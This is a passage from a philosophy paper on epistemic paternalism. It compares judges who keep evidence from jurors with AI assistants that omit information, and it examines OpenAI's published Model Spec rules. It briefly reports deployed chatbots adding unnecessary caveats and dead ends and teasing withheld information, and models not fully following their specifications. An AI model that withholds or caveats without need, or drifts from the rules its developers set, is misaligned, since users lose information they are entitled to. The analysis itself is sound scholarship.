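Begon answers on Shiffrin's behalf that the lender uses his control of the money to influence what the borrower does to his own body, which is the borrower's decision. A defender of the courtroom example can give the same answer. The judge controls whether the evidence is admitted, but she uses that control to influence the verdict, which is the jurors' decision.

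Suppose instead that Rob hides his keys because Fatima drives recklessly and he is afraid she will run somebody over. He distrusts her at least as much as before, but he no longer seems paternalistic. This follows from Groll's explanation of the original case. Groll thinks competent adults have a right that nobody else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation. Rob violates that right when he hides the keys to protect Fatima's hearing, but not when he hides them to protect pedestrians. A judge who excludes evidence because she is afraid for the defendant is like Rob in the changed case.

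Shiffrin could agree about the changed case for a different reason, that endangering pedestrians was never within Fatima's legitimate control. But a juror's control over the verdict is also limited. A borrower's body is his own whatever the terms of his loan, whereas a juror has standing to judge the defendant only under the rules of the trial, under which she must decide whether the admitted evidence proves him guilty. Excluding evidence changes what she has to decide about without overruling her decision.

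Shiffrin writes that a full account of paternalism would have to work out what a person has authority over "just in virtue of being an agent". Read strictly, this might settle the matter, because nobody has authority over a stranger's liberty on that basis, and so even the verdict falls outside the account. But it seems fairer to count authority that comes from a role, since in her own conference example the right to finish a question comes from being a participant whose turn it is. Jurors have real control in their role. An American judge can't order them to convict or punish them for acquitting, and the prosecutor can't appeal an acquittal. If a judge told jurors that the defendant was plainly guilty and that she would keep them there until they said so, she would be taking over their decision because she distrusted them, and Shiffrin's account explains well what they could resent about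 that.

Too many things would count as paternalistic if, as a defender might insist, jurors controlled more than the rules of the trial suggest and were therefore entitled to everything that bears on a man's guilt. Suppose the jurors convict on the strength of the crowbar alone, and an appeal court reverses the conviction because no reasonable jury could have found the case proved. The appeal judges deliberately replace the jurors' judgement with their own, because they think theirs is better, on a matter the jurors controlled. This fits Shiffrin's conditions more closely than exclusion does, since it overrides the verdict itself. But it would be strange to call the reversal paternalistic toward jurors who went home a year ago and may never hear about it.

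(This applies only to some appeals. If the court reverses because the trial judge explained the law wrongly, it needn't have any opinion about the jurors.)

One can defend the appeal court's reversal by saying that jurors never had the authority to convict on inadequate evidence. The same defence applies to exclusion, because jurors never had the authority to convict on excluded evidence either. The reversal and the exclusion are both paternalistic unless the rules of the trial determine what jurors legitimately control, in which case neither is.

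Disqualifying a biased juror raises the same problem. Suppose a shopkeeper who has twice lost her stock to burglars says during jury selection that she would convict anyone who owned a crowbar, and the judge sends her home. This shows a stronger and more personal distrust than keeping a record from twelve strangers does. In *The impartial jury and democracy*, Schwartzberg (2025) considers the plausible view that a jury's impartiality depends on the individual jurors. If so, the judge is assembling a jury fit to decide, and the shopkeeper loses no decision because she didn't have one yet.

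This is harder to say about a juror who has already heard three days of evidence when the judge discovers that she used to be married to the defendant. She had a share in the verdict, and the judge takes it away because he doesn't trust her with it. To avoid calling this paternalistic, someone has to say that her control was never legitimate, and only the court's own rules about who may serve could have made it illegitimate.

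So distrust of jurors is not enough to make exclusion paternalistic, even on Shiffrin's account, which gives distrust the largest role. Its third condition has to limit which acts count as paternalistic, and if appeal courts don't act paternalistically under that limit, the judge at the burglary trial doesn't seem to either.

### An interest in being trusted

Jurors may still have a good complaint even if exclusion is not paternalistic. Fox (2019) points out that which acts we should count as paternalistic depends largely on why the category is worth having. Many who define paternalism by its motive use the category to pick out a particular kind of insult. Someone could therefore drop the word "paternalism" and argue that exclusion insults jurors in much the same way as Rob insults Fatima.

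Excluding evidence out of distrust doesn't insult jurors in quite the way paternalism does. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, discusses a suggestion by David Enoch, one of the three philosophers who think courts shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for knowledge. Enoch sees nothing wrong in having a true belief that someone is about to choose badly, but suggests that acting on it may be wrong. He borrows Quong's loan example and imagines the borrower, a friend, asking why it's your business what he does with the money. If you ignore the question, you deny the value of his authority over his own life. A juror could ask a judge the same thing about the verdict, but the judge has a good answer, because somebody else may go to prison.

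In *Justifying the Jury* (2018), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg gives a better account of what jurors could object to. She allows that we might justify juries purely by their ability to reach just outcomes, but then we need some reason to think they have this ability. Her reason is that jurors are local experts, and that courts choose them by lot from nearly everybody. At the burglary trial, jurors from the area might know how many people there carry a crowbar in the van for work. Schwartzberg argues that if the system relies on ordinary citizens' competence in this way, they acquire an interest in "epistemic respect", meaning recognition that they are presumptively as competent to judge as anyone else.

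A court summons jurors because it thinks they are fit to decide whether a man committed burglary, yet it excludes evidence of his earlier burglaries because it thinks they are unfit to hear it. A juror who noticed this could complain even if she never wanted to know about his record, and her complaint wouldn't depend on whether exclusion was good or bad for her.

The complaint is more serious if the court distrusts only some people than if it distrusts nearly everyone. Schwartzberg is concerned with recognition of *equal* competence, and people can be equally bad at something. In another paper, Schwartzberg describes how American jury service was essentially restricted until the 1960s to "key men", prominent members of the community, on the ground that jurors ought to have superior minds and morals. That restriction plainly implied that everyone else was inferior. A rule that keeps criminal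 records from whoever decides the case, on the ground that hardly anybody weighs them well, implies nothing about how one citizen compares with another.

The judge sees the record because somebody has to read it to rule on it, and in a jury trial she doesn't decide whether the man is guilty, so her access isn't the privilege it may seem. The complaint would be stronger if judges sitting alone could freely use evidence that they keep from jurors, because the law would then be treating judges as better reasoners than jurors. As the dispute over judge-alone trials showed, courts relax the part of Rule 403 about unfair prejudice when there is no jury. So Rule 403 may be open to this complaint even if Rule 404(b) isn't.

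*Justifying the Jury* accepts that just verdicts and respectful treatment can conflict, but argues that reforms made out of respect for jurors may improve verdicts. Explaining exclusions to jurors would be an easy reform of that sort. A judge could tell them at the start that courts exclude certain kinds of evidence because people in general, lawyers included, find them hard to weigh. She wouldn't have to reveal whether the defendant has a criminal record.

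### What jurors may find out for themselves

Schwartzberg's argument is about how courts regard jurors, but the interference condition depends on what courts do to them. The judge at the burglary trial met that condition only because the court also forbade the jurors to look up the defendant.

Without the ban on research, excluding evidence would hardly interfere with jurors. Jackson remarks that we all withhold evidence from almost everyone around us, and that it would be absurd to call all of that paternalism. She suggests counting only intentional and significant interference. Dworkin counts withholding information as a clear case when it is information "that the person has a right to have", and jurors have no right to the defendant's record. He finds it harder to classify a father who doubts that his daughter can manage money and so leaves her share to her brother to spend on her behalf.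 She had no claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty. A juror who could read about the defendant at home would be in a similar position, because the court would only have declined to give her something.

The ban does take away a juror's ordinary freedom to look people up before the verdict. If she tries, she faces dismissal from the jury or punishment for contempt of court. In England and Wales, Parliament made research by jurors a crime in 2015, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

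But she held that liberty as a citizen, not as a juror. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* recounts that the early English jury was a group of witnesses whom the court assembled to report on facts they supposedly already knew. A medieval juror who had asked around about the accused was doing what the court wanted. Modern American jurors must learn the facts only from the evidence the parties present, and they usually swear to give a true verdict according to the evidence. The burglary jurors never had the liberty, as jurors, to investigate the defendant, so the judge couldn't have taken it from them.

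There is a small exception in some American courts, which let jurors submit written questions for the witnesses. This gives them a limited power of inquiry as jurors. If a juror writes "Has he done this before?" and the judge doesn't ask it, the exclusion restricts an inquiry she was entitled to begin. But she was entitled only to submit the question, on the understanding that the judge might refuse it.

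The ban on jurors researching a case online isn't mainly a sign of distrust, either. Lawyers want to answer the evidence against their clients, and they can't do that if jurors gather it privately. If a juror reads online about a burglar who has the defendant's name but is a different man, neither lawyer can correct her, because neither knows what she read. The same problem would arise if she were a professor of statistics, so someone could think jurors are superb reasoners and still support the ban.

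### Consent and consultation

Jackson argues that Ahlstrom-Vij's non-consultation condition is too weak and should instead require that the person doesn't consent. Suppose I ask whether you would mind my interfering with your inquiry. You say you would, and I do it anyway, perhaps by threatening you until you form the belief I want. This seems paternalistic, even though I consulted you.

Suppose the judge in the burglary trial tells the jurors on the first morning that she may keep back some evidence that could mislead them, and asks whether anyone objects. Two of the twelve do, and she carries on as planned. On Ahlstrom-Vij's wording, she has consulted everyone, so she can't be acting paternalistically toward any of them, whatever her motives. On Jackson's wording, she may still be acting paternalistically toward the two who objected. Jackson's verdict is surely better, since asking people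 and then ignoring their answer doesn't show them much respect.

Under her condition, a single ruling could, oddly, be paternalistic toward a juror who resents it and not toward one who is content with it. But Jackson also holds that paternalism needn't be directed at anyone in particular, as when a government builds a wall around a dangerous part of a mountain hike. We can call the wall paternalistic without asking each hiker whether she would have gone there.

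In a real trial, the jurors don't know about the ruling on the convictions, so they can neither agree to it nor refuse. Dworkin intends his no-consent condition to cover people in that position. Whether jurors consent therefore depends on whether they agreed to something more general, and Jackson thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to what people need to consent to. She imagines a student who finds a philosophy book in the library, reads it and changes his views. He never agreed to the author writing it, but he chose to read it, and that seems to be the choice that matters. For a juror, the corresponding choice would be to try the case under the court's rules.

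Courts summon jurors, so jurors don't take the oath freely. If they did, Bernal and Axtell would be right that jurors willingly accept the withholding of information. In the United States, someone who ignores the summons can face a fine or a few days in jail, and someone who turns up but refuses to swear or affirm risks being in contempt. The oath may still bind a juror, as it does a reluctant witness, but it is poor evidence that she agrees to have information withheld. Some jurors are pleased to serve and would leave admissibility to the judge even if they had the choice, while others would rather not serve.

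So exclusion interferes with at least some jurors without their consent. That doesn't make it paternalistic, any more than it makes a speed limit or a tax paternalistic. But it does mean that we can't show exclusion isn't paternalistic just by saying that every juror consented to it by taking the oath. The beneficiary objection has to succeed without that argument.

### What people do with evidence they should ignore

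Experiments offer some evidence about what jurors have really accepted, because courts sometimes try to exclude evidence after jurors have heard it. The judge then instructs them to disregard it. Sklansky (2015) thinks such instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others.

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested one of those circumstances in 1997. They gave 81 mock jurors a summary of a murder trial. Some read that the judge had admitted a wiretap recording in which the defendant incriminated himself. Others read that the judge had ruled the recording inadmissible and told the jury to disregard it, either because it was too hard to make out or because the police had obtained it illegally. A control group read nothing about a recording. About a quarter of the control group voted to convict, compared with about four-fifths of those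 for whom the judge admitted the recording. The conviction rate was again about a quarter among those told that the recording was too hard to make out, but more than half among those told that the police had obtained it illegally.

The groups had only about 20 people each and there was no real defendant, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the pattern suggests that people consider the reason for an exclusion and don't simply defer to the judge. They seem to accept an exclusion meant to keep them from reaching the wrong answer, and to resist when the evidence is good and the court excludes it to serve some other policy. So if jurors consent to anything when they take the oath, it is probably to the exclusion of misleading evidence. That is awkward for anyone who uses exclusion as an example of epistemic paternalism, because the exclusions that best fit the improvement condition are the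 ones jurors are readiest to accept.

It is unclear which kind of exclusion keeping out a criminal record would resemble. The two burglary convictions are genuine, and they mislead only if jurors give them too much weight. A juror who doesn't believe she would do this may see no more reason to ignore them than to ignore an illegal recording. The people in Wissler and Saks's experiment read an instruction limiting their use of the defendant's record, but they don't seem to have followed it.

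*When Objections Backfire* describes another explanation for jurors' resistance, that they feel an instruction to disregard threatens their freedom to consider all the available evidence. In an experiment Wolf and Montgomery published in 1977, mock jurors whom the judge specifically and firmly told to ignore some testimony wanted to use it more than jurors who received no such warning, and the testimony influenced them. If this is right, many jurors think they are entitled to consider all the evidence. They may be wrong, for the reasons already given, but they haven't wholeheartedly agreed to let the judge choose.

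Real jurors also look for what the court has left out. In *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics*, Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar analysed videotapes of forty civil juries deliberating in Arizona. Courts generally try to keep jurors from considering whether the parties have insurance, and from allowing for lawyers' fees when they set damages. Insurance came up in about 85 per cent of the deliberations, and lawyers' fees nearly as often. Diamond and Vidmar conclude that courts are wrong to treat the jury as a blank slate, and propose separating the topics on which silence helps from those that need another approach.

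The tapes are of civil cases, so they don't show what jurors would say about a burglary defendant who doesn't testify. They do suggest that much of the jurors' curiosity is reasonable. A juror who wonders whether an injured driver's insurer has already paid his hospital bills is usually trying to keep him from being paid twice. If the court says nothing about insurance, she still thinks the question is relevant and has to guess the answer. A court that trusted her a little more could tell her why she shouldn't consider it.

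Shiffrin's fourth condition requires the interferer to think her own judgement is better in some respect, and judges have less reason to think so than one might expect. In 2005 the magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich and the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski reported experiments in which 265 judges decided hypothetical cases, some with a piece of inadmissible information and some without it. In a rape case, about half of the judges who knew nothing about the woman's sexual history convicted the defendant, compared with about a fifth of those who had read about it and ruled it inadmissible. Judges also failed to disregard a confidential conversation between a client and his lawyer, settlement demands and a plaintiff's old criminal conviction.

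The judges did better with a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. Roughly a fifth of them convicted, whether or not they had read the confession. Kassin and Sommers's mock jurors had trouble disregarding this sort of evidence, which was reliable but illegally obtained. Perhaps judges are used to the rule and believe in it. Lay people might do as well if someone explained the rule properly, but neither experiment tested this.

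So a judge could reasonably trust herself more than the jurors with an illegal confession, but probably not with a criminal record. If she keeps the record from them because she thinks nobody, herself included, weighs such things well, she is like a smoker who won't keep cigarettes in a flat she shares with another smoker. She distrusts her flatmate, but she doesn't consider herself any better. The rulemakers might claim better judgement because they wrote Rule 404(b) at leisure, with no particular defendant in front of them. But that would be a reason to distrust the judge as well as the jurors.

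## What AI assistants withhold, and for whose sake

In the invented case of the chatbot that leaves brain tumours out of its answer about a headache, the designers' only reason is that they want the user to have a more accurate idea of what might be wrong with him. Premise 5, that filtering for the sake of the user's own beliefs protects nobody other than the user, is about this kind of filtering. Developers also have other reasons to keep things out of an answer, most of which have little to do with improving what the user believes.

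Some developers publish the rules they want their assistants to follow. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models obey such rules, notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, maintains a long specification. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) pairs many of its rules with sample questions and good and bad replies, so a reader can often see what the company wants left out, and sometimes why. The edition discussed here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The first, in December 2025, added principles for teenage users. The second, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

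### Four reasons for leaving something out

Suppose someone has a recipe for a chemical weapon and wants to check that it is right. He lists the steps and asks innocently whether the assistant knows of any use for the mixture. OpenAI recommends that the assistant say it doesn't, and add that the steps sound like some industrial process. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission but still prefers it to a refusal, because a refusal would confirm that he was on the right track. The reply deliberately leaves him worse informed to protect the people he might poison. It rests on the harm principle, as a drink-driving law does, and isn't meant to improve his beliefs.

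Other omissions protect the provider. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its aims. Some of its models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users see at most a summary. OpenAI says this is because the reasoning may contain material that breaks its rules, and also for "competitive reasons". Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can keep secrets too. In one sample, a company has told the assistant not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, and if a user asks, the recommended reply is that it isn't sure. The user learns less, and the company doesn't claim that this is for his benefit. But embarrassment alone is not supposed to justify silence. The rules forbid the assistant to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, and require it to write a critique of OpenAI if a user asks for one.

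Omissions can also protect the user's health or safety. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to the release notes, these users should see less potentially harmful content, and the assistant should refuse to take part in substance misuse or efforts to conceal harm. So a fifteen-year-old who asks how to hide his drinking from his parents shouldn't get tips. This is ordinary paternalism toward children, which few people object to.

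An earlier change is harder to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and asked for replies that acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. A man convinced that his neighbours are beaming signals through his bedroom wall might ask which household devices could do that. A truthful list would probably make him more certain. Leaving it out protects both his health and the accuracy of his beliefs. The motives for withholding it are mixed, but unlike the judge's, both concern the same person, so the omission is paternalistic toward him whichever is stronger.

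That leaves omissions meant to improve the user's beliefs, the only candidates for direct epistemic paternalism with no other motive. Likely examples are leaving out claims that a developer judges misleading and declining to argue only one side. OpenAI rejects paternalism about one-sided requests. It says that a user who asks for an argument that cities should ban buildings over three storeys should get one, and that refusing because such a ban could harm cities is a violation. Even a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader should get an argument, with a reminder that his policies killed millions.

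### Possible cases of filtering for the user's beliefs

Three of OpenAI's rules come closer to paternalism. Under one, the assistant should omit a detail if it is uncertain about it and the answer doesn't need it. If a user asks when a bridge opened and the assistant is unsure who designed it, it should give the date and leave out the designer. This keeps a possible falsehood from the user. But it is no more paternalistic than a witness refusing to guess the colour of a car, because the doubt is about the assistant's information, not about how well the user would weigh it.

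On questions where people disagree, OpenAI also wants the assistant to describe the significant views fairly, present the strongest arguments for each and give them space in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. A fringe theory of climate change would therefore get a sentence where the mainstream account gets a page. Playing a view down like this is a form of AI filtering, just as leaving it out is. A developer could do it because readers would wrongly infer equal support from equal space. OpenAI gives a somewhat different reason. It says an assistant should help humanity and not shape it, and presents balance as a way to let users reach their own conclusions. Both reasons support the same reply, so we can't tell from the reply alone whether anyone is trying to correct the user.

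The most paternalistic of the three rules applies to personal decisions. When a user writes that she isn't sure she likes her boyfriend any more and asks whether to leave him, the recommended reply is that only she can decide, followed by a question to help her think. Telling her to leave violates the rule, which users can't override. The assistant withholds a verdict partly so that she will reach her own, like the mathematician in Croce's example who first advises a colleague to work through a solved problem from scratch.

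Even so, this probably doesn't withhold anything she needs to believe the truth. A chatbot that has read one sentence about a relationship has very little evidence about it, and an honest adviser with so little evidence would also decline to give a verdict. The section is also mainly about keeping the assistant from displacing the people in a user's life. If the rule is paternalistic, it seems meant to serve her independence more than the accuracy of her beliefs. Someone who counts intellectual virtues as epistemic goods could still classify it as epistemic paternalism, but a veritist would have trouble doing so.

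OpenAI has one rule explicitly meant to protect users' ability to form informed opinions, but it restricts outside developers. Where users expect objectivity, as they do in ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let developers' customisations introduce biases or omissions that could undermine that ability. Dworkin's example of a cigarette ban similarly restricts manufacturers for smokers' benefit. But the ban also restricts smokers, who can no longer buy what they want, whereas a ChatGPT user who wants a biased argument can still ask for one.

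### Lying by omission

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and, to avoid being "paternalistic", puts as many as possible at the lowest rank, where a hint from the user is enough to set them aside. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. OpenAI also tells the assistant to mention when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. In one example, a user who has said he is saving for a house announces that he is quitting his job tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. The recommended reply raises the house before drafting anything, and OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a violation. This is close to ordinary paternalism, but the assistant gives the user a reason to reconsider rather than hiding information from him.

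OpenAI's default rule against lying bears most directly on the headache. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information as lying by omission when the information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A related rule forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or selectively omitting viewpoints.

A designer who wants to leave out brain tumours has a reason to do so only if mentioning them would change what the man believes about his headache. But the rule protects exactly that kind of information, so the better her reason for filtering, the more the filtering looks like a lie of omission. She could reply that "understanding of the truth" covers only changes for the better, and that a frightened man who hears about tumours ends up understanding his headache less well. The wording allows that reading, but the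 same reading would excuse anyone who hid a fact because he was confident that his listener would draw the wrong conclusion, which would make a rule against misleading people rather weak.

OpenAI's samples suggest a different way to handle information that people tend to misread. In one, a user asks how exam scores differ between ethnic groups in the United States, a question whose answer many people misuse. The recommended reply gives the figures and adds that a complex mix of factors, including wealth and schooling, influences the scores. The equivalent for the headache would be to mention tumours and say how rarely they are the cause.

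OpenAI, the developer of a product or the user can override the default with an explicit instruction, as the company that hides its use of GPT-4 does. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it will never use its own hidden instructions in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise doesn't bind a business that builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's models. If the business told the assistant never to raise alarming diagnoses, the assistant would probably comply, unless a higher rule or OpenAI's separate usage policies prevented it.

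### Telling users that something is missing

At the burglary trial, nobody tells the jurors that the judge has kept evidence from them. Under OpenAI's rules, whether an assistant tells users that it is withholding something depends on what it is withholding. If a developer has ordered it to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, it should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment breaks the rules because it hides the conflict. If a user asks about confidential instructions, the assistant should decline without explaining why, because a refusal is better than a lie. The assistant may answer as though it didn't know only when a refusal would itself give the secret away, as with the chemical weapon.

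None of these approaches works well for the headache. If the assistant announced that it had left out one unlikely but frightening cause, the man would guess it within seconds and would probably be more worried than if it had told him. The judge has the same problem with the convictions. But an assistant could describe its habits in general terms, for instance by saying that it has listed only the common causes and will go through the rare ones if he wants. He would then know that the list was incomplete without learning what was missing.

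### From rules to behaviour

Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, but an assistant may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow its rules, which it usually writes for behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, may accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation.

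The company has published test scenarios that cover as many of the rules as it can, with a few examples for each. It reports that newer models comply broadly better than older ones, though it attributes a little of the improvement to judging old models by rules written after them. Because the company is measuring its own products, people outside it have reason to want independent measurements, which *SpecEval* aims to provide.

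Neither kind of test is designed to detect whether an assistant withholds information to keep the user's beliefs accurate. A test of compliance compares a reply with a rule. If the rule requires the assistant to mention tumours and the reply doesn't, the reply fails, whether the omission came from fear of a lawsuit, a wish to spare the user worry, an attempt to keep his beliefs accurate or a gap in training. To isolate the concern for accuracy, a researcher would have to vary one thing at a time. She might send the same headache question from a user who says he panics about rare diseases and from one who says he stays calm about them, and count how often the replies to each mention tumours. She would also need to ask readers afterwards how likely they think a tumour is, because this kind of filtering succeeds only if it leaves people better informed.

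OpenAI's release notes contain some evidence about withholding, though no numbers. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of its ChatGPT models, reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats. It said the update responded to user feedback, and that benchmarks don't always capture such problems. Two weeks later, another update cut down on teasers, in which the model would hint at three things it could tell the user without saying what they were. A teaser withholds information, and it is hard to see how that improves the user's beliefs. OpenAI has a rule against optimising replies to keep people on the site when that doesn't benefit them, so the teasers may well have been an unintended result of training rather than a policy.

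### Choosing what to mention

If the teasers were an accident, they weren't paternalistic either. Jackson counts interference with inquiry as paternalistic only if it is intentional and significant, and many gaps in an assistant's answers are unintentional. When a conversation grows too long for ChatGPT to process, for instance, the system drops some of it and tends to keep the newest and most relevant parts. A user who mentioned a head injury a hundred messages ago might then get an answer about his headache that ignores the injury. That could be dangerous, but nobody decided that he was better off not knowing the two might be connected.

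In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) distinguishes manipulation, in which someone sets out to influence another person's beliefs, from influence that may be unintended. He adds AI to an example from Bondy, in which Claire grows up among racists and later learns that no scientific evidence supports her racist beliefs. A propagandist could use AI to target her with racist material. But a search engine or social network that adapts to her tastes could also keep other views from reaching her and make her beliefs harder to revise, without anyone intending it. Coeckelbergh thinks both diminish her control over what she believes. Only a deliberate influence could be paternalistic, and the propagandist's isn't, because he acts for his cause, not for Claire's sake.

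A test of intention alone would still cover too much. An assistant that lists five causes of headache leaves out dozens of others, and in a loose sense its designers intended this, since they wanted short answers. Jackson places interferences on a scale. A neighbour who chats about his day and a friend who recommends a book are near the innocent end. Purposely sharing some facts and not others is further along, and brainwashing and threats are at the far end. The list of headache causes belongs near the innocent end if the designers chose those five because they were common.

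The same five causes might appear on the list because the designers went through a longer one and struck out whatever would frighten people. The two lists look identical, so it helps to see what happens next. Suppose the man writes back, "Could it be a tumour?" If the assistant left tumours out for brevity, that reason has gone, since he has shown that he wants to know, and it should answer plainly. If it left them out because he would make too much of them, the reason is as strong as before, or stronger, because he is already worried. An assistant that changes the subject at this point is filtering. (The test works only in one direction. A designer who filters the list might let the assistant answer direct questions, on the ground that an evasive reply would alarm him even more.)

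Significance is harder to judge than intention, because an omission can be trivial by one measure and large by another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a tumour is 1 in 1,000. If the assistant doesn't mention tumours, the man never considers one and his credence is close to 0. If it does, he panics and his credence jumps to 0.10. A cause with a probability of 0.001 is among the first things to cut from a short answer for lack of relevance. But leaving it out changes his credence by about a hundred times that probability, so to him it is probably the most important omission in the reply. An editor cutting for relevance would leave tumours out because they are improbable, but the kind of filter premise 5 describes exists because of the jump in credence.

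Whether this amounts to interference also depends on what else the man can do. Excluding the burglar's convictions interfered with the jurors largely because the court also forbade them to look him up. Nobody forbids the man with the headache to search online or ask a doctor, so the filter keeps much less from him. But a juror can easily wonder whether the defendant has a record, even after the judge's ruling, while someone who takes a chatbot's list to be complete has no reason to look elsewhere, though he is free to. The more he relies on the assistant, the more significant the interference becomes.

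The order of an answer raises the same issue in a milder form. Jackson notes that the order of evidence often affects what people conclude, and that a speaker has to put something first. She compares this to a cafeteria, which has to put some food at eye level and might as well choose healthy food. An assistant that mentions tumours last, after tension and dehydration, withholds nothing. Its designers were nudging the man if they chose that order to keep him calm, but not if they were just listing the causes by probability. Jackson is inclined to count some such nudges as epistemic paternalism, though of a kind that hardly anyone would mind.

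### Filters the user has chosen

A person who asks for a filter has been consulted, so the non-consultation condition for epistemic paternalism isn't met. Suppose the man with the headache begins by writing that he panics about rare diseases and wants to hear only about common ones. The assistant may then leave out tumours intentionally, for the sake of his beliefs and with a large effect on them, but this isn't epistemic paternalism, because he asked for it. The result is the same under Jackson's stricter condition, that the person doesn't consent. In one of OpenAI's samples, a frustrated user writes that he doesn't want to hear about both sides, and the assistant agrees to present things from his perspective for the rest of the conversation. The assistant isn't overruling him, even though his request may make his beliefs worse.

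OpenAI wants requests like this to be explicit when they concern truthfulness or objectivity. The way a user writes can change an assistant's tone, but only a clear instruction should change its factual stance, so that he knows he has asked for the change. This matters for the non-consultation condition. If an assistant noticed from the man's messages that he was anxious and began to leave out rare diseases, it would be responding to his needs without asking him, and he couldn't object to a filter he didn't know about. Letting him switch the filter off in a menu he has never opened would not be much better.

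It also matters who chooses the one-sided answer. In another sample, a developer has told the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says it doesn't and argues against the policy. OpenAI permits this and acknowledges that the user may not know that anyone has changed the default. The user would have been consulted if he had asked for the one-sided answer himself. He didn't, so the reply meets the non-consultation condition. It would be paternalistic only if the developer gave the instruction for the user's own good, which is unlikely.

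People can consent to a filter without knowing what it will remove. Coeckelbergh observes that people who use AI to shape their own beliefs may run into limits they aren't aware of. A user who asks for only good news to cheer himself up probably didn't mean to miss a flood warning for his street. Jurors who accept a judge's authority over the evidence similarly don't know what she will exclude. But the user wasn't summoned, and he can change his mind. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one, so if he later asks whether there was any bad news, the assistant should tell him about the flood.

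## Whether the courtroom justification applies to AI assistants

When a user asks an AI assistant to filter its answers, the request authorises the filtering. A developer needs some other justification for leaving brain tumours out of an answer about headaches without asking the user. Courts seem to offer one, since judges routinely keep misleading evidence from jurors and few people object. But if judges do this mainly to protect defendants, their justification covers the developer only when a misled user could harm someone else.

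### What justifies exclusion in court

The most obvious reason for keeping evidence from jurors is that their mistakes harm the defendant. If they give too much weight to his two burglary convictions, he is the one who goes to prison. The man with the headache mainly harms himself if he loses sleep over nothing or ignores a tumour. That doesn't by itself make it wrong to filter the answers he gets, but the developer can't justify it, as the judge can, by saying that it protects someone else.

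The defendant also has a right to a jury that does its job properly. The political philosopher Jason Brennan defends this right in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He imagines one jury that convicts without having paid attention, another that convicts because of its bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He thinks that none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, and that the government would act unjustly by knowingly enforcing it. Under his more general competence principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable group, or made badly by a normally competent one.

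The principle concerns how a jury decides, so a jury can violate it and still reach the right verdict. Brennan compares such a jury to a doctor who chooses a drug by asking a witch doctor to read alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the soup happens to spell out the right drug. Likewise, a juror who convicts a guilty man only because she gives his record too much weight has wronged him. This is true even if most juries are careful, because his wasn't. Brennan's own remedies are to keep unfit people off juries and to refuse to enforce verdicts that we know were badly made. Excluding evidence is a milder way to protect the same right, since it removes something that might lead ordinary people to decide badly.

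But the competence principle covers only serious decisions that someone imposes on other people by force. The man with the headache imposes nothing on anyone, so even if he chose a treatment at random, he would not violate anyone's rights.

Some features of a trial also make excluding evidence less harmful to jurors and harder to abuse, though they give the judge no reason to exclude it. For example, a juror's role is to answer one question, which the court sets. The man with the headache chose his own question and may change it. Perhaps he wants to know about tumours because his aunt had one, or because he is about to buy life insurance. Joshi's worry that withholding evidence damages beliefs on other questions is therefore harder to answer for AI assistants than in court, where he thought it mattered little.

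The restriction on jurors also ends with the verdict, when they become free to look the defendant up, but the restriction on a user has no such end. If the man has another headache next winter and asks again, he will get the same list.

Both lawyers know what the jury isn't hearing. They argue about it while the jurors are out of the room, and an appeal court may correct the judge if she gets it wrong. Nobody argues on behalf of the man with the headache, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows there is anything to argue about. A developer could remedy some of this by publishing its rule and letting outsiders test the replies. Even then, the man with the headache, who has the most to lose from a bad answer, wouldn't know what had been left out. In court, the person with the most to lose is the defendant, who knows exactly what the jurors aren't hearing and can usually let it in.

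### Five people ask about the same man

How much of the courtroom justification applies depends on who is asking. Suppose the burglary defendant's two convictions are public, an assistant can search for them, and its developer thinks people make too much of criminal records. Over several years, five people give the assistant his name and ask whether he has a criminal record. The last column of the table is based on the developer withholding the record to prevent the mistake described in the third column.

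| Who asks | What the person decides | Who bears the cost of overrating the record | What withholding it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious newspaper reader | Nothing in particular | The reader, slightly, who ends up with a wrong opinion | Paternalism |
| A woman he has asked out | Whether to date him | Mostly the woman, who turns down someone she might have liked | Paternalism |
| A landlord | Whether to rent him a flat | Mostly the man, who doesn't get the flat | Protection of the man |
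| A voter, when he stands for office | How to cast one vote | The public, who may get a worse council, and the man | Protection of others |
| A juror in his trial | With eleven others, whether he is guilty | The man | Protection of the man |

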